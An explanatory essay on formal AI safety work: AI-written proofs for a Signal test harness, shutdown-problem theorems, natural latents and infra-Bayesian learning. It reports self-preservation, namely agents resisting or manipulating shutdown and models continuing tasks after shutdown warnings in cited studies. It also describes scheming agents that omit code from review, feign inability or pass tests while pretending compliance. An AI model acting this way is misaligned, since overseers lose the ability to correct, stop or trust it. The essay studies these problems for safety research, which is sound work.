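The process still relied on the agents' judgement in places. Agents wrote the first definitions of what each processor instruction does, which form part of the world model. If one of those definitions were wrong, the proofs might describe a processor that differs from the real one. Agents also chose the roughly 1 per cent of the codebase that people should look at again, so a hostile agent could leave out the passage that mattered. People could avoid this risk by reviewing all 26,000 trusted lines themselves, which would be laborious but far easier than reading the proofs.

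EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. They don't cover the Signal app either, so they probably wouldn't catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the proofs treat low-level cryptographic components as assumptions. DeepMind had a head start from the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work and has not disclosed the cost, so it is hard to say how expensive it would be to repeat this elsewhere. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, is working with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation on a separate project to verify the protocol and its source code.

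The result supports Dalrymple's forecast that useful proof-writing ability would arrive without a dedicated ARIA team. It is weaker evidence for the programme's original applications, because a processor's manual defines what each instruction does and nobody has a comparable manual for a supply chain. ARIA chose a field where world models are unusually easy to get right when it turned to cybersecurity.

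### What a paradigm change would cost

The finished Signal proofs would remain valid no matter what replaced language models. They would hold even if the Gemini agents turned out to have been scheming, although people would then want to review the specifications and definitions again.

However, a proof about machine code applies to one version of a program. When Signal releases new code, somebody has to prove the properties again for whatever changed. If nobody produced new proofs, the existing ones would gradually stop covering the software people use. Developers could keep running today's language models to maintain the proofs, but those models might fail on the most difficult systems.

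A new kind of AI might even be better at writing proofs. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker gives feedback that is harder to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. An agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning could learn from that feedback with little human text, and it wouldn't matter if its reasoning were opaque. Continual learning wouldn't affect finished proofs either. A hostile system could refuse to find proofs or pretend it couldn't, but it could not make a strict checker accept an invalid one.

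Writing specifications is a more likely bottleneck. A system that had learned little from human text might prove theorems well but still be poor at translating a bank's requirements into formal language, which would leave that work to people and older models. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit from AI agents still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as open questions whether alignment methods will survive paradigm changes and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

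A sudden jump in AI capability could also invalidate the assumptions behind a finished proof. The Signal proofs assume that attackers can't break certain cryptographic components. If a much more capable AI broke one, the kernel would still accept the proofs, but messages might no longer be secret.

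## Agent foundations: theorems about accepting shutdown

The Signal proofs are about a program whose code people can read, but agent foundations researchers try to prove things about agents that may not exist yet. One of the field's best-known problems is how to make a capable agent accept shutdown.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, because it can usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. For example, a robot that only wants to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is switched off. Soares and colleagues wanted agents with no such incentive, and thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't. AI control researchers plan for that kind of system.

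### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and assumed that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected score. Its programmers have written one function, N, for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, S, that rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

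1. shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button;
2. doesn't try to stop people from pressing it;
3. doesn't press it itself or try to get people to press it;
4. builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursues N.

The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if someone does. If the agent expects to score 10 by working and 5 by shutting down, it will sacrifice some of its work to keep people away from the button. If shutting down scores 15 instead, the agent has an incentive to make people press the button, and may do so by alarming them.

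Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, tries to balance the two cases:

score if nobody presses = N

score if someone presses = S + f(*a*), where f(*a*) = E[N | no press, *a*] − E[S | press, *a*]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, and E is the average over what might happen. In the example, f is 10 − 5, so both cases score 10 and the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. After a press, f is a fixed bonus, so the agent maximizes S by shutting down. This works for any N, even a badly written one.

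The agent has no reason to keep shutdown working in the things it builds. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey shutdown commands would lower N by 1 point. If they don't obey, a press of the shutdown button would lower S by 1,000 points, but f would rise by 1,000 to compensate. So the agent builds machines that won't stop, because that keeps the 1 point of N.

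The agent may also start pressing its own button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and f makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

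Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix the coin problem, but they considered the machine problem harder. Even defining "shut down" is difficult, since an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping immediately. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman later described a safety layer for utility maximisers and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", though hostile forces could still break it.

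Other researchers have changed the kind of agent instead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the main ideas in its title. (Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for losing another.)

### Why an uncertain agent would wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a reason to want its off switch. In the game, a robot has a plan whose value to a human is U. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but it isn't sure what U is. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or describe the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

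Acting is worth E[U]. If the human knows U and decides perfectly, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

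Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the plan if it is bad.

But if the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This is still better than switching off if *e* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that U is +10 and not −20.

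| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act | Switch off | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking a human who is always right, and it loses a point by asking one who is wrong a tenth of the time. At that error rate, the robot stops asking once it is about 95 per cent sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The same reasoning is a problem if the robot is wrong about whether it or the human has better judgment.

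Developers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn about U only from the human. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

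Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction was the right goal. The off-switch theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's goal is the human's actual utility, but giving a machine that goal is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

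### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a more general theorem in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets it out. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from its later choices, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

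*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing the preference by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent may prefer a productive hour to a wasted one, but it has no preference between an hour and a day. This differs from a tie, which would break if someone added one coin to either option. An agent that satisfies POST would still have no preference if someone added a coin to the day.

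Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent ignore how likely each trajectory length is when it chooses what to do. Suppose an agent will collect 10 coins if people shut it down early and 100 if they don't, and each is equally likely. It can pay one coin to cut the chance of early shutdown to 10 per cent. An ordinary agent expects 55 coins if it doesn't pay and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 if it does, so it pays. An agent of Thornley's kind only compares outcomes of the same length, 9 coins with 10 and 99 with 100. Paying would leave it one coin worse off at either length, so it doesn't pay.

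In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could change how long the game lasted. The training reward fell when an agent kept choosing the same length. To score well, an agent had to vary the length and collect as many coins as possible at each length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger networks and to two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. They then gave the language models an unfamiliar kind of choice, in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. According to the team's summary post, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, training roughly halved Qwen's average probability of paying, which had been 0.62 and ended at 0.30. Llama's started at 0.42 and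 dropped to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on 1 per cent or fewer.

The training carried over to a new situation to some extent, which is encouraging. But a neutral agent should never pay, and the probability of paying was still 0.30. If an agent had five independent chances to interfere and took each with probability 0.30, it would interfere at least once 83 per cent of the time. Developers could avoid most of this by always using the model's most likely answer, but the underlying tendency would remain.

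Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. He compares it to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would be better off with the money. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, a neutral agent ignores that it could do more by running for longer. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent takes the 100. Both get the maximum score on the researchers' usefulness measure, because it compares an agent only with the best possible result at the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. The loss arises only when the agent controls how long it runs, so it should be small if people make that decision.

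Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when he asks. An AI that cared about people's wishes might likewise accept a shutdown request, particularly an urgent one, because an urgent request would be evidence that carrying on was dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the claim that capable agents will resist shutdown by default. But as a safety argument, it depends on the AI caring about people's wishes, and POST is meant for cases where nobody can be sure that it does.

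### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025) argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that one ordinary reward can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements. He instead gives the agent five separate scores. In order of importance, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

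The agent adds up the scores, with weights chosen so that the task can never outweigh approval. For example, let the weights be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and let the task score range from −1 to 1. Waiting for approval adds 10 points and acting without it subtracts 10, a difference of 20. Truthfulness can change the total by at most 12, irreversible effects by 5 and the task by 2, which adds up to 19. Disabling the switch can only lower the remaining score. So the best policy is always to wait for approval.

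Nayebi proves that an agent following the best policy in a single round also preserves its off switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. The outcome can still be bad, because the agent may wait for a human who then approves a harmful plan. To show that people benefit on average, he has to assume that they stop the agent whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average. The rules of the game also guarantee that the agent stops if the human says no.

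In practice, developers would have to train the agent on learned versions of these scores. Nayebi shows that the chance of failure in one round grows in proportion to the errors in the learned scores. His abstract describes these as mean-squared errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over every possible history. Such a limit is much harder to establish, because testing a sample can show that errors are small on average but not that they are small everywhere. An agent trying to raise its score would also tend to find the cases where the learned scores were wrong.

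Nayebi's result for many rounds covers only agents that care very little about anything beyond their next step. It uses a discount factor, γ, which is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Every safety margin must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible score). One of the margins is always smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, which his other conditions keep below 2/9 of the sum. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 2/9, which means γ must be below 0.1. Even for these agents, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows more than tenfold with each extra step, so it is more than a billion times higher over ten steps than over one.

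Soares and colleagues had rejected the similar approach of penalizing the agent for deception and for blocking the button. They thought the agent would look for ways to influence people that didn't meet the programmers' definition of deception, and compared adding the penalties to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. Nayebi's weights stop the agent from sacrificing honesty to do better at the task, but it could still mislead people in ways that don't lower its honesty score. He accepts that making the scores accurate is the main remaining problem, and regards it as a standard one for machine learning.

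He also proves a limit, similar to those based on Rice's theorem, on verifying agents that an attacker might have altered. He argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but such a check doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards.

### The origin of a goal and its form

None of these theorems depends on how the agent got its goals, which could have come from human text, a badly written reward or an attacker. But each theorem requires the goals to have a particular form. The robot in the off-switch game has to want what the human wants, Thornley's agent must have no preferences between trajectories of different lengths, and Nayebi's must weigh its five scores as he specifies.

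Suppose the robot in the off-switch game also values staying on, by an amount V. With the original 60 per cent confidence, acting is worth V − 2. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 6 + 0.6V, since she leaves the robot on 60 per cent of the time. The robot therefore still waits if V is below 20, but disables the switch if V is above 20, regardless of why it values staying on.

AI control is motivation-agnostic because an effective sandbox would contain a robot with any value of V. These theorems depend on V, so they aren't motivation-agnostic. In Carlsmith's terms, they belong to motivation control, and in a safety case they would support a claim that the system is trustworthy.

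They do require less of an agent than good values. Utility indifference allows the programmers' N to be full of mistakes, and an agent that satisfies POST could want something terrible and still not resist shutdown. Developers would have to get only one feature of the agent's preferences right, but they would also have to notice the danger and shut the agent down in time.

The theorems also have an advantage over control, because they assume no upper limit on the AI's ability. The off-switch inequality is as true for a superintelligent robot as for a simple one. A control argument fails once the model can find attacks that its red team can't.

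### Does a trained system meet the premises?

To rely on one of these theorems, a developer would have to show that a real system has preferences of the required form. Nobody writes down a language model's preferences, so the evidence has to come mainly from the model's behavior.

Thorstad reviews the most comprehensive study of how models respond to shutdown, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, all from 2025, still answered later problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2 per cent. Researchers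 at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

Thorstad reasonably concludes that this is weak evidence that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It is also weak evidence that they meet the premises of any of the theorems, which are about agents with a settled preference about shutdown. A model may not have such a preference if a change of wording can move it from 72 per cent to 2 per cent.

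*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests, which would let developers try many more situations. But a model that was only pretending to accept shutdown would pass any test it recognised as a test, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

Developers also need the preferences to carry over to situations that training didn't cover. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved that they might not if an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, because in some new situations most of those functions favour staying on. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. But his evidence comes largely from language models, which have learned what people mean by stealing. An agent trained mainly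 by reinforcement learning might group situations differently, which would make his reply less convincing.

In other ways, a new paradigm might suit the theorems better. Thornley and colleagues' first agents learned to vary the length of their runs without any human text. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would choose plans by estimating how good their outcomes would be, which is closer to the agents in the theorems than a language model is. If researchers could read those estimates, they could compare the system's estimate for a plan with its estimate for the same plan plus disabling the off switch. That would be more direct evidence than behaviour, as long as the estimates determined what the system chose. Programmers could also write Nayebi's scores into the system's reward function, but if Byrnes is right about how such a system learns, it might only learn not to get caught lying.

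Opaque reasoning wouldn't affect the theorems, but it would remove one source of evidence about the system's goals. Continual learning is a bigger problem because the off-switch robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. A system could pass every test at release and stop asking for approval a year later, even though its goals hadn't changed. A system that rewrote itself would also have to build acceptance of shutdown into each new version, and utility indifference gives it no reason to do so.

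If a system's abilities jumped suddenly, developers would probably have tested only a weaker version. The theorem would still apply to the stronger version if its preferences kept the right form, but testing that version would be much riskier, because a system that failed the test might be able to prevent its own shutdown.

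## Agent foundations: theories of learning and of shared concepts

The shutdown theorems apply only to agents whose preferences have a particular form. Other researchers in agent foundations look for facts about anything that learns to predict or act well, whatever its goals. Such a fact would apply to a language model, to Byrnes's brain-like AGI and to machines nobody has thought of yet. The search extends beyond AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth discusses agency in financial markets and in bacteria that look for sugar.

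One line of work is about when two different minds must share a concept, and another is about how well a learner can do in a world too complicated for it to model.

### When two minds must share a concept

People could supervise an unfamiliar AI more easily if it used concepts they understood. But two models of the world can make exactly the same predictions using completely different concepts, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a concept in one model must still translate into a concept in the other.

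A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its data but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas whose molecules it can measure. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions. In the simplest case, the data have two parts, X₁ and X₂.

- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither part of the data tells you anything more about the other. That is, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
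- Redundancy: each part alone nearly determines Λ. That is, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. Temperature nearly meets both conditions. You can determine it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant one.

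Wentworth's *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) illustrates the conditions with a biased die, but a coin is simpler. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch has 620 heads, you should expect roughly 620 in the second. But if you already knew that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, you would learn nothing new about the second batch from the first, so the bias mediates between them.

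Each batch also gives a good estimate of the bias. If *p* is the true chance of heads, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000), which is at most about 0.016, when *p* is 0.5. The estimates from the two batches will therefore usually be within about 0.04 of each other, which makes the bias approximately redundant.

### The translation theorem

Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the coin. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the models agree on the probabilities for the two batches, and that each observer's latent variable mediates between the batches. Alice's latent variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is also redundant.

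The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose each batch alone determines the value of Alice's concept. Once Bob's latent is fixed, the batches are independent, so the value Alice gets from the first is independent of the value she gets from the second. But the two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Bob's latent must therefore determine the value of Alice's concept.

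The converse holds because Bob can use the first batch itself as his latent. Once he knows that batch, he can learn nothing more from it about the second. Alice's concept can be a function of this latent only if the first batch determines it, and the same argument applies to the second batch.

With approximate conditions, the uncertainty about Alice's concept that remains after someone learns Bob's is at most

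ε(mediation) + 2 × ε(redundancy)

where the first error measures how much Bob's latent leaves the batches dependent on each other.

No batch of flips can determine the coin's exact bias, so Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example uses a coarser concept for Alice, which is whether the first batch came up mostly heads. Bob's concept is the exact bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The bias mediates perfectly, so the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

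"Mostly heads" translates well but isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If all you know is that most flips were heads, learning that the first batch had 900 heads still changes what you expect from the second. Alice could do better by rounding the bias to the nearest tenth, but she couldn't tell from a batch with 45 per cent heads whether to record 0.4 or 0.5. Finer rounding improves mediation but worsens redundancy, so even in this simple case the conditions hold only roughly.

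### What the theorem needs from an unfamiliar AI

The theorem doesn't depend on neural networks, human text or written reasoning, so it could apply to a system that reasons opaquely. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will carry over to later theories, much as Newtonian gravity is still used as an approximation to general relativity. Safety researchers could in principle do the same with concepts they want to keep using after a paradigm change.

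However, the assumption that Alice and Bob agree about the data is demanding. They may disagree about everything else, but they must give the same probabilities for the two parts. If Bob is a machine that measures the force of each toss and can predict individual flips, his probabilities no longer match Alice's, and the theorem as stated doesn't apply. A sudden jump in capability would make such a mismatch more likely.

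Natural latents also don't exist for all data. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from either part of the data and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Nobody has shown that honesty or harm meets even the approximate conditions. Even if a concept does translate, people still have to find the translation inside the machine. Wentworth and Lorell say it is "hard work" to figure out which words refer to which latents.

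They also think that many kinds of mind will tend to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are related, so a system with limited room for information has a reason to store it. This argument is informal and separate from the theorem, and evidence from trained networks bears on it.

### Do trained networks converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that as vision models and language models grew, the two kinds became more alike in which items they represented as similar, even though one processes images and the other text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this as evidence that convergence is the normal outcome.

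Later work has weakened the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider networks score higher on some similarity measures even when they have nothing in common, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. The researchers estimated the effect of chance in 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model by shuffling which picture went with which caption, then corrected for it.

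The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure that compares whole representations, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure that compares only each item's nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the agreement isn't only local. It compares the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model, and finds that better models also agree more about those links. Like Gröger and colleagues' work, it finds much weaker agreement on distances.

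Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. The usual test takes 1,024 pictures with captions and finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the two lists shared 13.5 per cent of their members. When the neighbours came from a collection of 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.8 per cent. That is still far above chance, but in a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose in a vision model and captions about the same make of car in a language model. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

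Broad categories may not be enough for safety, since telling an honest plan from a dishonest one requires finer categories than "plan".

The networks in these studies were also trained on much of the same human data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable for today's large models, and that separating the effect of shared data from the effect of a shared world is an open problem. Two networks trained on pictures and captions that people chose may agree because they learned what people find worth describing. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about an agent that learned mainly from its own actions.

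Models of molecules and materials are a somewhat better test, since many of them learn from physical simulations instead of human descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 such models, some of which read chemical structures as strings of letters and others as positions of atoms in space. Models trained on different datasets represented small molecules in similar ways, and the more accurately a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model.

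But when Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models structures very unlike their training data, nearly all produced representations that held little information. Training data also shaped a model's representations more than its architecture did. If this holds more widely, a new architecture trained on human text might keep much of what language models have in common, while an agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning might not. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in systems that predict the effects of their own actions. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would be such a system.

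Similar performance doesn't guarantee similar concepts either. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks with different training histories reached nearly the same accuracy but kept measurable internal differences and disagreed on about 3 per cent of their predictions.

Even a shared concept may be of limited use to an overseer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two systems could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate way to describe. A system may also represent a concept without using it. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a simple classifier that detected correct answers inside one language model also did so in others with 66 per cent accuracy, but removing the information it relied on changed at most 5.5 per cent of the models' predictions. Finding the concept of honesty inside an unfamiliar AI would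 therefore not show that the AI used it.

None of these studies tested mediation or redundancy directly. They give some support to Wentworth and Lorell's expectation that concepts converge, mainly for systems trained on similar data, but have no bearing on the theorem itself.

### Learning in a world too big to model

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda treats alignment largely as a problem about learning. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a world in which AI systems try to act for their users, although everyone knows only part of what the others want and will do. Kosoy hopes to prove that suitably designed learners would do well in such a world.

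Learning theorists measure success by regret, which is how much reward a learner loses because it didn't know the truth from the start. Over *T* rounds,

regret = *T* × V − expected total reward

where V is the reward per round that the learner could have secured if it had known the truth. Suppose regret grows like √*T*. Ignoring constants, the learner loses about 100 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round. Over a million rounds it loses about 1,000, or 0.001 a round. Its average reward therefore gets closer and closer to V.

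Proofs of this kind usually assume that the learner's list of hypotheses includes the truth. This assumption easily fails when there are other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock, paper, scissors, and Alice assumes that Bob picks each move with some fixed probability. To do well against every opponent of that kind, she has to watch him and adapt. If Bob does the same, his probabilities keep changing, so none of her hypotheses describes him. The grain of truth problem, which is still open, is to find a broad, natural list of hypotheses that includes the learners that do best against the opponents on it.

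An AI that deals with people, or with other AIs as complicated as itself, is in Alice's position. Theorists could drop all assumptions about the environment and require only that the learner match the best of a given set of strategies. This works when the set is small, but Kosoy and Pathak note that regret grows with the size of the set, and that in reinforcement learning such a guarantee usually requires an unmanageable amount of data.

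Alex Appel and Kosoy proposed another answer, infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Mathematically, it gives a set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single one. The learner values an action *x* by the worst average reward that any distribution in the set allows, then picks the action with the highest value:

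v(*x*) = min E[reward], over every distribution that the hypothesis allows for *x*

V = max v(*x*), over every action *x*

For example, suppose the true hypothesis is that option A pays between 0.4 and 0.9 on average and option B pays between 0.5 and 0.6. An infra-Bayesian learner chooses B, because B's worst-case average is 0.5 and A's is 0.4, even though A has the higher midpoint (0.65 against 0.55). The learner doesn't know these ranges at first and has to learn enough about them while an adversary picks any average within them. Its regret measures how far its payoff falls short of 0.5 a round.

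This target is modest, because a learner that got a reward of 0.5 a round from B would have no regret even if A would have given 0.9 every time. In return, the guarantee doesn't need a complete description of the world. The street model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with its unpredictable pedestrian, used the same idea.

### What has been proved, and what is missing

Most of the proofs so far are about bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the result, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that infra-Bayesian learners can achieve regret of order √*T* over *T* rounds in a large class of these problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, extended the theory to a broader class that includes simple reinforcement learning. Neither paper showed that a computer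 could run the learner in a reasonable time.

Kosoy and Pathak showed this for a special case. The options and outcomes are points inside balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating an option to its average outcome. Their learner keeps a region of option-outcome pairs that it treats as possible. It picks the option with the best worst case in that region and plays it repeatedly. If the average outcome falls inside the region, the learner has received about as much reward as it expected. If not, it enlarges the region. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the learner needs very few enlargements.

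In the simplest version, the learner plays each option for a block of *n* rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret over *T* rounds is about *n* + *T*/√*n*. For a million rounds, the best block length is around 10,000, and the regret is also around 10,000. A better version ends a block as soon as the results stray too far from the region, which lowers the regret to around √*T*, or 1,000. No learner can achieve a better rate than √*T* on these problems.

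Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. This happens, for instance, if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made up of all probability distributions over a finite list. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which learning is hard even though finding the best option is easy for someone who knows the truth. NP-hardness is about the hardest cases, so a learner might still handle typical ones, but without this kind of guarantee.

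Efficient learning would still not make a system safe. In a bandit problem, a mistake reduces the reward only in the round in which the learner makes it. Real-world mistakes can be irreversible, and learning theorists call situations that a learner can't recover from "traps". *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction by Brittany Gelb, covers traps as part of the basic theory. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a learner has a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds. It could have scored zero in 1,000 or more of those rounds, which would be a good record for choosing advertisements but a terrible one for running a reactor.

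Kosoy and Pathak's learner also knows from the start how to score each outcome, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to give a brain-like AGI such a scoring rule. If the rule is bad, a learner with very low regret would be good at getting the wrong thing. The theorem's usefulness for safety therefore depends on the system's goal in a way that a sandbox's doesn't.

There is also a little experimental work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in worst-case robustness, which these agents are designed to improve, but they are still far from competing with a language model.

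### The price of generality

A sceptic could say that these theorists achieve generality by leaving out whatever makes real machines difficult. Wentworth and Lorell's observers are perfect Bayesians who agree exactly about the data, and Kosoy's early learners had unlimited computing time. A theorem about every ideal learner may not apply to any machine people build. The hardness results strengthen this objection, because they show that an efficient guarantee can fail after a small change to a convenient special case.

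Wentworth and Lorell answer that their theorems tolerate small errors in the two conditions, and that the conditions are a first step that offers "any mathematical foothold at all" on a confusing problem. Kosoy and Pathak call their result "a small step" and treat computing time as the next thing to bring into the theory. Infra-Bayesianism also drops one important idealisation of standard learning theory, the requirement that the learner's list include a complete description of the world.

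That is a good defence of the research's direction, but the research may still be too slow. It took six years to get from the introduction of infra-Bayesianism to an efficient learner for one kind of bandit problem. If a new paradigm arrives within a few years, theorems that need another decade of work won't be ready.

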